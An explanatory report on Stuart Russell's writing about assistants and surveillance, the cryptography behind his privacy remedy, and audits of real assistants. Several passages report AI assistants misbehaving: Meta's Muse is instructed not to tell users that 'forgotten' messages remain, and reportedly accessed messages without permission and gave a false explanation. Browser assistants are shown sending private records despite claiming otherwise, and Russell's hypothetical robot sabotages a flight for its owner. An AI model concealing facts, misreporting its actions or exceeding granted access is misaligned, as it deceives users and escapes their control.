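# Stuart Russell on intelligent personal assistants and surveillance

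## What Russell wrote about assistants, privacy and surveillance

An intelligent personal assistant is software that uses information about a person's life to help with daily tasks such as keeping a calendar, paying bills or screening calls. Recent assistants that act without waiting for a request are called personal agents. To be of much help, an assistant needs a good deal of information about its user, and some or all of that information may reach its provider, the company that makes and runs it.

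Stuart Russell teaches computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and founded its Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Stuart Russell*. He also wrote an AI textbook with Peter Norvig that more than 1,500 universities use, according to Handelsblatt's *It's time to get rid of the CEO*. His book for general readers, *Human Compatible* (October 2019), is mainly about how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Russell proposes building machines that start out unsure of what people want and learn it from what people do. The book covers assistants and surveillance in neighboring chapters, for a total of about ten pages.

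The core of a modern assistant is a model, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters from data, and inference runs the trained model on a user's request. Pooling means combining information from many users to improve the assistant for all of them, and it mostly happens during training. An assistant that reads one person's email to answer that person is doing inference, and it needs the email whether or not anyone else's data was used to train the model.

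### Five claims about assistants

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019, p. 67) starts with unintelligent assistants, such as the smart speaker that carries out a purchase command from the television and the phone chatbot that responds to "Call me an ambulance!" by treating "Ambulance" as the user's name. These systems relied largely on canned replies, and he groups their failings under access, content and context. Access is what an assistant can sense. A speaker might pick up its user's voice but be unable to tell who else was in the conversation. Content is the meaning of what people say or type. Context is the connected goals, activities and relationships in someone's daily life, which early assistants could neither track nor reason about.

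Even so, these products had reached hundreds of millions of people, and Russell calls them "Trojan horses for AI." He uses the phrase to make a point about money rather than spying. With so many assistants already in use, any small improvement is worth billions of dollars, so improvements will come.

Russell thinks an assistant's most important ability is understanding content. If told that John is in the hospital, an early assistant might offer a stock phrase of sympathy. A better one would understand that the user's eight-year-old son is in a nearby hospital, perhaps with a serious injury. With some common sense, it would also work out that the boy is not at home and that his school needs to know. Russell writes on page 68 that such an assistant, given access to email, texts, phone calls and conversations in the house, could build a reasonably complete picture of the user's life, perhaps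 fuller than the one a nineteenth-century butler had of an aristocratic family.

Russell thought in 2019 that existing methods of probabilistic reasoning could do this, given a very large effort to model the events and transactions of ordinary life. He says few had made that effort, except possibly the builders of classified systems for intelligence analysis and military planning. Having hundreds of millions of customers changed this by spreading the cost, and it also lets the assistant fill gaps in its knowledge by learning from all of them. Russell expected a single agent, costing pennies a month, that would handle travel, shopping, bills and homework using one integrated picture of the user's affairs. The same design would extend to health, education and personal finance.

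Only then, at the foot of page 70, does he raise privacy, and he deals with it in one paragraph. It contains five separate claims:

1. An assistant that knows nothing about its user is probably not much use.
2. An assistant that cannot pool information from many users is probably not much use either, because it has to learn about people in general and about people who resemble its user.
3. Pooling need not cost anyone their privacy. Learning algorithms can run on encrypted data by means of secure multiparty computation, a set of methods by which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Users can therefore gain from pooling "without compromising privacy in any way."
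4. Whether providers will adopt such technology without a push from legislators remains to be seen.
5. Users will trust an assistant only if its primary obligation is to them and not to the company that produced it.

Russell's confidence in these claims varies a good deal. He says "probably" about what an assistant needs to know, leaves open how providers behave, and calls the condition on trust inevitable. He states the claim about encryption without qualification and supports it with a single endnote, which gives as an example a 2015 paper by Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov on privacy-preserving deep learning.

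Russell's reasoning also has a gap. He asks whether the need to know the user and the need to pool data force people to give up their privacy, and he answers no, but his reason covers only pooling. Learning on encrypted data might let a provider improve a shared model without reading anybody's records. That doesn't explain how an assistant could go through one person's messages and calls during inference without the provider seeing them. A model that runs entirely on the user's device might close the gap, as might encryption that extends to inference, but page 71 mentions neither.

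"In any way" is also hard to reconcile with a warning Russell gives much later in the book. On pages 186 and 187 he writes that provably secure digital systems are often still open to attack, because the proof assumes a purely digital process and the machine is a physical object. An attacker can recover a password from the sound of a keyboard, or observe an encryption calculation through voltages on the power line. Russell is cautioning readers about proofs that an AI system is safe, and he does not mention assistants there, but the warning applies to them too.

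### The automated Stasi

Russell's chapter on misuses of AI opens with the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, which kept files on the great majority of households, monitored phone calls, read letters and hid cameras in apartments and hotels. On pages 103 and 104, Russell focuses on the labor and records this required. He writes that, by some estimates, more than a quarter of working-age adults were informants. He puts the paper records at perhaps twenty billion pages and says the incoming information began to exceed what any human organization could process. He cites Wikipedia's article on the Stasi for the workforce, so the informant figure deserves some caution, but his argument requires only that watching a whole population by hand took an enormous amount of labor.

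AI removes that limit because software that understands speech, text and video can do both the listening and the filing. Under a regime that uses it for control, every citizen would in effect have a personal Stasi operative on duty around the clock.

Russell then turns to relatively free countries, where the data are commercial. Companies collect and sell records of purchases, browsing, appliance use, calls and texts, employment and health. Phones and connected cars reveal their owners' locations, and street cameras recognize faces. Software can merge all this into a fairly complete picture of what each person does, whom they like and how they will vote. His remark that the Stasi will look like amateurs is about this merged commercial data.

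Russell also explains how surveillance can be used to control people. The crudest method he describes is automated blackmail, in which a system spots someone doing something they shouldn't and writes to them to extract money, or obedience if the aim is political. The money also serves as a reward signal for reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error, so the system would get better at finding profitable victims. Russell recalls that when he suggested this to a security expert in early 2015, the expert laughed and said it was already happening.

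Tailored persuasion is subtler. A system that tracks what someone reads, prefers and probably already knows can shape a message to that person, then observe whether they open it, how long they stay and which links they follow. It can use each response to adjust the next message. Russell writes on page 105 that this is how the algorithms that select content on social media came to affect political opinion.

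Governments can also act directly, by rewarding and punishing measured behavior. Russell objects that such a scheme treats citizens as learning algorithms for the state to train, and that it ignores the misery of living under constant monitoring. Kindness would also lose its meaning, because visiting a sick friend would count for no more than stopping at a red light. And people would learn to optimize the official score instead of the conduct it is supposed to measure.

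### How the two passages connect

Russell never mentions personal assistants on pages 103 to 107. He cites phones, cars and cameras there as sources of data, but not smart speakers. His paragraph on assistants and privacy doesn't use the word "surveillance."

On pages 74 to 76, Russell connects assistants and surveillance through the technology they share. He writes that the progress in understanding speech that makes for a good assistant would also let a machine follow all the world's phone calls, a job that would otherwise take about twenty million people. He notes that some clandestine agencies had long searched calls for key words and had moved on to turning whole conversations into searchable text. Understanding all the conversations at once would be even more useful to them. At the end of the section he mentions privacy invasion and social control on a global scale, and defers them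 to the next chapter. He does not say that the assistant's own knowledge of its user would be used for surveillance, and he makes only some of the points needed for that argument.

| Step | Origin |
|---|---|
| A useful assistant holds a reasonably complete picture of its user's life. | Russell, pages 68 and 70 |
| Assistants have a place in the homes and pockets of hundreds of millions of people. | Russell, page 68 |
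| Unless something prevents it, the provider can read what the assistant knows. | Unstated, though his question about giving up privacy presupposes it |
| Whoever holds such a picture can blackmail people, steer their beliefs, or reward and punish them. | Russell, pages 104 to 106 |
| An unprotected assistant therefore gives its provider, or a state with power over the provider, a means of surveillance that the Stasi never had. | Inference from the steps above |
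| Secure multiparty computation removes the provider's ability to read the data. | Russell, page 71, for pooling only |
| Providers may not adopt it unless the law makes them. | Russell, page 71, as an open question |

Engineering can do the most about the step that Russell leaves unstated, since a provider's access depends on how it designs the product. The step about control is harder to prevent through engineering. Tailored persuasion requires a system that knows a person, chooses what that person sees and observes the response. An assistant does all of this in its ordinary work, and it could tilt its advice toward its provider's interests even if no records left the user's phone. Encryption would prevent the dossier but not this kind of influence. Russell seems to have something similar in mind on page 101, where he imagines the assistant as a lawyer, accountant and political adviser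 who is always on call, provided that economic and political interests have not co-opted it.

### Loyalty

Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, called that condition loyalty. They define an AI system as loyal to the degree that its design minimizes conflicts of interest, makes any remaining conflicts plain to see, and gives priority to the user's interests, which for an assistant means putting the user before the provider. They write that an assistant that appears simply to be helping may also be gathering data for its provider's profiles and advertising, supplying material for machine learning, or steering purchases toward particular products. Doctors and lawyers have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put their clients first, but the makers of assistants had no such obligation.

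They think disclosure alone would not fix this, because companies would either bury the declarations in terms of use that nobody reads or repeat them so often that users dismiss them unread. They focus instead on how the provider makes money. A provider that earns money from what the assistant does will be tempted to act against the user's interests, but has less reason to if it earns money from people using the assistant, through a subscription or the price of a phone. They also make "extreme regard for privacy" a criterion of loyalty, which applies to a system's reasons for keeping data as well as its reasons for sharing them. They allow for pooling, but ask that assistants exchange information in anonymized and encrypted form.

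This comes close to Russell's position on page 71, but Aguirre and colleagues are less sure that the market will reward loyalty. They observe that consumers have often preferred speed, convenience and a low price to privacy, or have noticed its absence only when it was hard to reverse. Both views can be true, because Russell's prediction concerns trust, and people may well keep using an assistant they do not trust.

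Later in the book Russell raises an objection to loyalty itself. On pages 215 to 217 he imagines a robot, Robbie, that serves only its owner, Harriet. She has booked a meeting with the secretary-general for the evening of her twentieth wedding anniversary, and Robbie resolves the conflict by arranging a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. Russell says a robot that serves Harriet's preferences would never do this if she is scrupulous, but might also steal for her if she is indifferent to other people. Making her legally liable would only teach Robbie to avoid detection, and plenty of selfish behavior is legal. For example, Robbie could walk past a heart attack victim so that Harriet's ice cream does not melt. Russell concludes that it is hard to make a loyal AI work unless it also considers other people's preferences.

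The two passages are consistent because an assistant can rank its user above the corporation that provides it (page 71) and still give weight to everyone else's interests (page 215).

In reply to the story of the delayed plane, Aguirre and colleagues argue that true loyalty means reflecting the user's own values, which for most people include consideration for others. This answer covers a scrupulous Harriet, but the problem is an indifferent one. For her, they propose a required minimum weight for other people's interests and some hard ethical limits, which is roughly the extension Russell asked for. They concede that their proposal would not stop bad actors from using assistants to do harm.

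Neither work applies the objection to surveillance, although it has some force there. Russell counts it as a shortcoming that an early smart speaker could not see who its user was talking to. An assistant that could see this would also observe spouses, children and guests, and a perfectly loyal one would tell its owner what it learned about them.

### Russell's statements since 2019

His public warnings in recent years have mostly concerned larger dangers. The interview with Handelsblatt deals with regulation and the risk of AI getting out of control. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports his warning that the race between companies could end in human extinction. There is no known retraction or revision of the proposal on page 71, but one may exist, since Russell has lectured and testified often since 2019.

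Earlier editions of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence* assumed that designers give an AI system a fixed objective. In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig (2020) drop that assumption and say that the system may be uncertain what the people it serves really want, and has to learn what to maximize. An assistant built this way needs evidence about its users, so the change adds to the demand for personal data. Russell had already described how machines might gather such data on page 180 of *Human Compatible*, where billions of them share what they observe of billions of people, "subject to privacy constraints, of course."

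## Proofs, attacks and speed tests of computing on encrypted data

Russell's claim that people can pool data without losing privacy depends on secure multiparty computation. Its simplest building block is secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking parts that reveal the number only when someone combines them.

### Secret sharing

Suppose three users hold the numbers 7, 12 and 5 and want a company to learn the total and nothing else. They work modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any result. The first user picks a random number, 61, and sends it to server A, then sends 46 to server B, because 61 + 46 = 107, which is 7 modulo 100. The other two users split their numbers the same way.

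| | Input | Sent to server A | Sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 7 | 61 | 46 |
| Second user | 12 | 30 | 82 |
| Third user | 5 | 88 | 17 |
| Total, modulo 100 | 24 | 79 | 45 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes the result. The totals, 79 and 45, add up to 124, which is 24 modulo 100, the right answer.

Neither server can work out an input from its own column. Server A has 88 from the third user, whose number could still be anything from 0 to 99, with every value equally likely. Server B holds 17 if the number is 5, and 72 if it is 60. A faster computer would not help, because the column contains no information about the inputs.

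AI models also need multiplication, which takes more work. In a method that Donald Beaver published in 1991, the servers start with shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product, *c*. To multiply *x* by *y*, they reveal *x* − *a* and *y* − *b*, which look random because *a* and *b* are random. They can compute shares of the answer from the identity *xy* = *c* + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*y* − *b*)*a* + (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*). Each set of random numbers can be used only once, and running a language model takes an enormous number of them.

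Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, run language models on two servers with this kind of arithmetic, using a power of two in place of 100. They assume that an adversary controls at most one server and that this server still follows the protocol while trying to learn what it can, which is known as semi-honest security. They also assume that a dealer supplies the random numbers. The dealer could undo the masking by colluding with one of the servers.

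These assumptions are standard. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems for running language models and similar networks privately. Of these, 55 assumed semi-honest parties and only four defended against parties that break the rules.

The assumption that the servers do not collude matters most for surveillance. A company that runs both servers, or a government that can compel both operators, can put the two columns together and read every input. The mathematics cannot prevent this, so users have to rely on the independence of the institutions involved.

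### What the total gives away

Even with honest servers, the protocol hides the inputs only while the calculation runs. Suppose the company also publishes 19, the total without the third user. Anyone can subtract that from the full total of 24 to get the third user's input, 5. A company could expose inputs this way by accident, for example by publishing a total every day while users join and leave. The protocol would still be working as designed, because it is meant to reveal each total.

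Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. Shokri and Shmatikov (2015), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, the paper that Russell's endnote cites, give the usual definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single item, and a calculation *f* that includes some randomness. For any set of outputs O,

Pr[*f*(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*f*(D′) ∈ O].

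The number ε, often called the privacy budget, sets how strict the limit is. When ε is 0.1, adding or removing one item can make an output at most about 1.1 times as likely. The factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10, which is barely a limit.

A company can meet the definition by adding enough random noise to each result to hide the most that any one person could contribute. If every user's number lies between 0 and 20, the standard method with ε at 1 adds noise with an average size of 20. The two published totals might then be 41 and 6, and someone who subtracts one from the other learns almost nothing about the third user.

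However, 41 is also a poor estimate of 24. With a million users the same noise would be negligible, so differential privacy suits the large pools of data that Russell had in mind. But each release weakens the privacy guarantee. Two releases, each with an ε of 1, together guarantee only an ε of 2, and training a model may involve thousands of rounds.

### Federated learning and secure aggregation

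In federated learning, each user's device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the provider only the resulting changes to the parameters, called updates. Updates still contain information about that data, so in 2017 Keith Bonawitz and co-authors at Google published a protocol for secure aggregation, a form of secure multiparty computation that reveals only the sum of users' updates. Secure aggregation is the widely used technique closest to Russell's proposal.

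One server is enough because the users work together to hide their numbers from it. Suppose the first and second users agree on the secret number 40, the first and third on 25, and the second and third on 63. In each pair, one user adds the secret and the other subtracts it, working modulo 100. Instead of 7, 12 and 5, the server receives 72, 35 and 17. These add up to 124, which is 24 modulo 100, the sum of the original numbers, because the secrets cancel out. Phones often lose their connections, so users also give each other shares of the information needed to remove a missing phone's secrets.

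The protection depends on having enough real participants. A provider that controlled every participant but one could subtract its own updates from the sum to get the victim's, just as subtracting 19 from 24 exposed the 5.

Google uses federated learning in its phone keyboard, Gboard, to improve word suggestions. In 2023 Zheng Xu and co-authors at Google reported training more than twenty of the keyboard's language models with federated learning and differential privacy. Only two also used secure aggregation, which supplies the cryptographic part of Russell's remedy. For the rest, users had to trust Google with their individual updates.

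### The 2015 paper on pooled training

Russell cites Shokri and Shmatikov as an example of learning on encrypted data, but their system does not do this. Each participant downloads some or all of the shared model's parameters, trains on local data, and uploads a selected fraction of the resulting changes, which the server adds to the shared model. Shokri and Shmatikov write that applying secure multiparty computation to deep learning "remains an open problem," and they present their method as much more efficient than cryptography. They mention multiparty computation as one possible way to exchange the updates, but did not build that version.

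Their results do support Russell's view that pooling is valuable. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and on street photographs of house numbers, and compared sharing with putting all the data in one place and with leaving each participant to train alone on 1% of it.

| Training method | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All data in one place | 99.17% | 92.99% |
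| Sharing 10% of updates | 99.14% | 93.12% |
| Sharing 1% of updates | 98.71% | 89.86% |
| Sharing 0.1% of updates | 96.45% | 74.81% |
| Each participant alone | 93.16% | 81.82% |

Sharing a tenth of the updates gave essentially all the benefit of pooling. The networks were small, though, with about 105,000 and 314,000 parameters, while the language models discussed below have billions.

The evidence on privacy is weaker. Shokri and Shmatikov add noise to the updates to achieve differential privacy, but they state the privacy budget, ε, separately for each uploaded number. Uploading a tenth of the digit network means sending about 10,550 numbers, so an ε of 1 for each adds up to about 10,550 for a single pass through the data, which is no protection in practice.

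Without such noise, the updates can expose training data to the server. Phong, Aono and colleagues pointed this out about the 2015 system in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (2017). The leak can be seen in a single artificial neuron, which multiplies each input *x* by a weight and adds a constant called the bias. In training, the update to the weight is proportional to *x* times an error term, and the update to the bias is proportional to the error term alone. Dividing the weight's update by the bias's update therefore gives *x*. This recovers the input exactly if the update comes from a single training example, and gives a blend of the inputs if it comes from many. Phong and colleagues fixed the leak by encrypting the updates so that the server could add them without reading them, without reducing accuracy.

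Encrypting updates does not protect users from each other. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, attacked the system as an ordinary participant who sees only the shared model. To find out what a victim's pictures in some category look like, the attacker trains a second network to produce images that the shared model assigns to that category, then labels these images as something else and trains the shared model on them. The victim's device now has to learn finer details to tell the real pictures from the fakes. Its updates add those details to the shared model, which the attacker uses to improve the fake images.

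In one test, forty honest participants each trained on photographs of a different person, and an attacker with no data reconstructed a victim's face. The attack still worked under differential privacy with privacy budgets of 10 and 100 per parameter. At a budget of 0.01, both the attack and the training failed.

This is a serious result for small groups in which one category belongs to one person. It matters less for a keyboard with millions of users, because the attack produces typical members of a category, not specific records, and a typical member identifies no one when many people contribute to the category. The attacker also breaks the rules that Shokri and Shmatikov had assumed participants would follow.

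The attack does not refute differential privacy, as Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge. The privacy budgets were very large. Even a budget of 0.01 per parameter adds up to an ε of about 1,000 if a participant uploads every parameter. The noise was also designed to hide single records, but it needed to hide everything on a user's device. The paper mentions protection for whole users as an alternative, and the Gboard models of 2023 used it with far smaller budgets. Hitaj and colleagues also argue that secure aggregation would not stop their attack, because the attacker never needs to see an individual update.

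The proofs support part of what Russell wrote. A provider can compute a sum over its users without seeing what any of them contributed, as long as the servers do not collude or enough honest users take part. The proofs do not support his phrase "in any way," because the trained model is a result computed from everyone's data.

No improvement in cryptography could make the phrase literally true. If ε is zero, changing one item in the data has no effect on the probability of any output. Any dataset can be turned into any other by changing one item at a time, so every dataset gives the same output probabilities and the model has learned nothing. If pooling data teaches an assistant anything, it must also reveal something, and the practical question is how little it can reveal.

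A model may also reveal things about people who contributed no data to it. Russell wants assistants to learn from people who resemble their user. A model that has learned how shopping habits predict illness can be applied to anyone whose shopping habits are known, and neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy prevents this.

### Running a model on encrypted requests

All of this concerns training. Federated learning does not hide a user's requests, or the messages needed to answer them, from a provider that runs the model on its own servers. Shokri and Shmatikov solved this by giving every participant a copy of the finished model to run privately. That works when the model fits on the user's device, but the largest models don't fit.

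Another possibility is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data while they stay encrypted. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The user's device turns the request into numbers and encrypts them with a key that it keeps. The server runs the model on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result, which only the device can decrypt. This takes only one server, so nobody has to trust two companies not to collude.

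This guarantee has fewer gaps than the one for pooling, because only the user receives the result and no published total can leak information. Fan and colleagues still assume that the server follows the protocol, and they do not cover side channels, the physical leaks that Russell warns about later in his book. The server also learns the length of the request. And once an assistant books a flight or sends a message, someone else learns about it.

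The main obstacle is speed. The encryption scheme in these systems lets the server add and multiply encrypted numbers, but a language model also needs exponentials, division and square roots, which the server must approximate with long chains of additions and multiplications. An encrypted number can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the server has to refresh it with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. *Cerium* (2025) needed 5,890 bootstrapping operations to process a request of 128 tokens (roughly a hundred English words) with Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters.

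Language models first process the whole request, then generate the reply one token at a time. Fan and colleagues, *Cerium* and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed the first stage. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) studied the second, estimating the total time by adding up the measured times of the model's parts. *ROSETTA* (2026) has since compared a newer design with Cachemir, so Cachemir may no longer be the fastest.

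*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) encrypts even the choice of each token, so the user's device can go offline until the reply is ready. The method is much slower, and the test used GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards.

Secure multiparty computation can also run a model on hidden requests. In 2023 the PUMA system took 164 seconds per token to run a seven-billion-parameter model on three servers connected by a fast local network. Das and colleagues give figures for SIGMA (2024), which uses two servers and a dealer, and BumbleBee (2025), which combines multiparty computation with homomorphic encryption.

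| Source | Method | Model | Hardware and network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cerium* | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | Eight B200 GPUs in one machine | 43 s for a 128-token request |
| Fan and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | One H100 GPU | 366 s for a 128-token request |
| You and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | One H100 GPU | 94.5 s for a 128-token request |
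| You and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs in one machine | 21.6 s for a 128-token request |
| Yu and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | One A100 GPU | About 97 s per generated token |
| *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* | Homomorphic encryption | GPT-2 small | H100 GPUs | 544 s per generated token |
| SIGMA, in Das and colleagues | Multiparty computation | 7 to 13 billion parameters | GPUs; servers exchange 12 to 19 GB per pass | 23 to 38 s per pass through the model |
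| BumbleBee, in Das and colleagues | Both methods combined | 7 to 13 billion parameters | CPUs; parties exchange 5.6 GB per token | 832 s per generated token |

For comparison, *Cerium* reports that one GPU processes the same request without encryption in 0.02 seconds. A 200-token reply would take more than five hours at the speed Yu and colleagues estimate.

SIGMA's seemingly faster time excludes preparation. Before each pass, the servers need 255 to 419 GB of single-use random material. In tests on BERT and GPT-style models, Ma and colleagues cut SIGMA's running time by a factor of 1.24 to 1.50 and the size of this material by 20% to 24%. BumbleBee needs no second company because the user's device is one of the two parties, but that device would have to exchange gigabytes of data for every token.

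Ranking these systems by their times would be a mistake, because Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among their 62 systems was tested under matching assumptions. They also found that the largest model run under full cryptographic protection had stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while ordinary models had passed a trillion. They project that a model with 70 billion parameters would take between two minutes and several hours per token with cryptographic protection, compared with tens of milliseconds without it.

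Computing on encrypted data is quickly getting faster, however. On one A100 GPU, You and colleagues ran BERT-Base, a small model for classifying text, in 24.6 seconds, about 24 times faster than an earlier system's reported time. But Cachemir would need to be some 500 times faster to generate text at about the speed people read, roughly five tokens a second. A useful assistant would also have to process far more than a hundred words of its user's email.

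Narrow tasks are closer to practical. With eight H100 GPUs, You and colleagues ran BERT-Base in 4.9 seconds, which would be fast enough to flag an urgent message without reading it. But using eight data-center GPUs for five seconds per message is hard to reconcile with Russell's assistant costing pennies a month. Processors that isolate and encrypt data in use, known as trusted hardware, are much faster, but users have to trust the chip as well as the mathematics.

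## What audits, press investigations and court records show about assistants in use

Today's assistants mostly work on data their providers can read, so what a provider learns depends on the product's design, the provider's policies and the law. Outsiders can't inspect a provider's servers, so they have had to read an assistant's instructions, record what leaves a user's computer, or give an assistant invented interests and see how advertisers respond.

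### What Muse records about its users

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on September 8, 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as "secure, private" and says it can offer help unprompted. Muse keeps its instructions in files that users can open, and the reporter Harry Booth read them for TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026).

Every hour, Muse updates pages about its user and the people who come up in the user's chats, messages and emails. The pages cover how the user met each contact, their shared interests, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group. Someone who has never used Muse can therefore have a page in several users' files.

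Muse also reviews each day's conversations at night, tries to infer goals the user has not stated, and notes which prompts get the user to act. An example in the instructions reads, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." This practice is close to the tailored persuasion Russell warned about, but the example doesn't show whether the nudges would be used to get someone to do something like finish a tax return or to spend longer in Meta's app.

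The instructions direct each agent to pass on lessons from its user, such as when nudges are most persuasive, after removing names and other identifying details. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole and does not send them directly from one user's agent to another's. Meta is therefore pooling what agents learn without using Russell's remedy. Unlike differential privacy, removing identifying details puts no mathematical limit on what a lesson reveals, and it depends on the agent recognizing every such detail. A lesson drawn from an unusual family quarrel might still identify someone, though one about late-evening reminders would not.

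Meta did not dispute the findings. It said Muse's data does not go to its advertising system, and that users decide how much access Muse gets and can tell it to forget specific things. However, the original message may stay in the chat after Muse "forgets" what it learned from that message, and the instructions direct Muse not to point this out. Users can delete their message history separately, according to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an October 2026 Associated Press story on KSL.

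Instructions are good evidence of what Meta designed Muse to do, but not of how reliably Muse does it, which employees can open the files, or what Meta later does with them. The files would look the same whether or not Meta's statement about advertising were true.

At least one user disputes that he had control over an assistant's access to his messages. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* (September 2026) repeats Inc. writer Jason Aten's account. Moments after he discussed the new iPhones with his podcast co-host, Muse suggested turning the conversation into a column. Aten remembered refusing Muse access to his messages, and said it gave him a false explanation when he asked. His recollection alone can't establish whether Muse ignored his choice or he had granted access without realizing it.

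### What ChatGPT remembers

Like Meta's assistant, ChatGPT takes notes automatically. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory, the store of facts that it carries from one conversation to the next. Only 4.64% of the updates followed a command from the user. ChatGPT extracted the rest from ordinary conversation, although OpenAI's help page at the time emphasized that users were in control and could teach ChatGPT things by telling it.

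The figure measures who starts an update, not whether users object. Russell's ideal assistant would also learn things without being told to, and ChatGPT's users can review, change and delete its memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) studied these memories through data donation, in which people request their own records under European privacy law and give them to researchers. Donated records have an advantage over instructions because they come from real use. But they contain only what the provider chose to return, and people who volunteer their chats may not be typical.

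### Experiments on smart speakers and browser assistants

Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022) tested whether information from Amazon's Alexa reached advertisers in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*. They studied Alexa as it worked before the current generation of AI. They set up ten Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account. Nine had an invented interest, such as fashion, dating or pets, and the tenth was a control. For each interest, they installed the fifty most-reviewed Alexa apps, known as skills, and played spoken commands to the speaker. Then they visited websites while logged in to each account and recorded how much advertisers bid to show that visitor an ad.

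Installing the skills made no detectable difference. After the spoken commands, the median bid for each interest was 1.9 to 5.2 times the control's, and the increase was statistically significant for six of the nine interests. The paper also reports bids up to thirty times higher, but that figure compares the top bids for the health speaker with the control's average, and health was one of the three interests for which the overall difference was not significant.

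The researchers found more direct evidence in Amazon's own records. When they requested the data on their accounts, the list of advertising interests for the fashion speaker included fashion and beauty products. Amazon had not clearly disclosed that it used Alexa interactions this way, and it updated its Alexa privacy pages after the researchers released their findings.

Iqbal and colleagues could see which companies the speakers contacted but not what data the speakers sent, because the traffic was encrypted. They also studied the record of which skills a person uses, and they report that Amazon did not use voice recordings directly to target ads. Their scripted commands were simpler than real conversations, so the study may have underestimated the effect.

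In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) tested ten AI assistants that run as Chrome extensions and have between 30,000 and 4 million installs each. A program on the researchers' own laptop decrypted everything the browser sent. With each assistant, they visited ten public and ten private websites, asked it to summarize the page, and followed up with a question. The private pages included their own email, bank account and medical records.

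Several assistants sent the contents of a health portal to their providers' servers. Merlin, with a million installs, also captured what the user typed into forms, including a Social Security number on the US tax agency's website. It sent users' questions to Google Analytics, which companies use to track visitors. According to its page in the Chrome store, Harpa did not collect user data, but the researchers recorded it collecting medical records, grades and private messages. They found no sign that any of the ten assistants monitored clicks and scrolling when the user was not using it, although some responded automatically to web searches.

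A second experiment tested whether the assistants built profiles of users. The researchers gave hints that the user was a rich man from southern California, born in the 1980s, who liked equestrian sports. They then asked each assistant yes-or-no questions about him. Four assistants got all five attributes right when the hints came through searches and chat. Two of these, Monica and Sider, also answered yes to the questions about age and horses without any hints, so their correct answers to those questions are weak evidence of profiling.

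ChatGPT for Google and the extension Copilot: AI Assistant provide cleaner evidence, because they answered no to every individual question in that control test. Neither learned anything about the user from pages he only browsed. But after Copilot summarized the same pages, it correctly answered the questions about where he lived and whether he liked equestrian sports, so its profile of him drew on more than what he typed.

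Perplexity's extension collected much less. It sent Perplexity only the page's address, and the company's server then fetched the page. That works for a news story but not for a page behind a login, so the assistant never received private pages and could not help with them. This supports Russell's first claim, that an assistant needs to know about its user to be much use. But asking permission for each new site, as the extension Wiseone did, is a less drastic protection.

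Recording traffic proves that data left the browser, but it doesn't show how long a provider keeps them or whether anyone reads them. The researchers also could not confirm that providers had erased the accounts' histories between tests.

More recent audits apply the method to chatbots themselves. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) analyzes the network traffic of the twenty most popular chatbots. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) covers general chatbots such as Claude, Grok and Meta AI, along with specialized chatbots for therapy and legal advice, where a leaked conversation could do more harm. It also monitors the code running on each page to trace data transfers to particular user actions and determine how trackers extracted the text. Neither method can track data that a provider sends to another company from its own servers.

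### What providers' policies permit

Privacy policies describe some of what providers do with the data they receive. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train their models on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic had asked for permission first, but announced in August 2025 that it would train on chats unless users opted out. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, because its written policies did not address training on chats and the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot.

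Every company seemed to keep at least some chat data indefinitely, and Amazon, Meta and OpenAI generally did so. Anthropic kept chats for five years, or thirty days if the user opted out of training. Only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and similar details from chats before training on them. Google warned users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a human reviewer to see. The companies usually excluded business customers' data from training unless those customers opted in.

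These policies are relevant to Russell's open question about whether providers would adopt privacy technology without pressure from legislators. In 2025 the largest American providers were pooling readable chats, and the protections that King and colleagues describe are mainly opt-outs, time limits and the removal of identifying details. However, the policies describe what companies allow themselves to do, and actual practice may fall short of that or go beyond it. Some state only that the company "may" use certain data. The policies also predate Muse.

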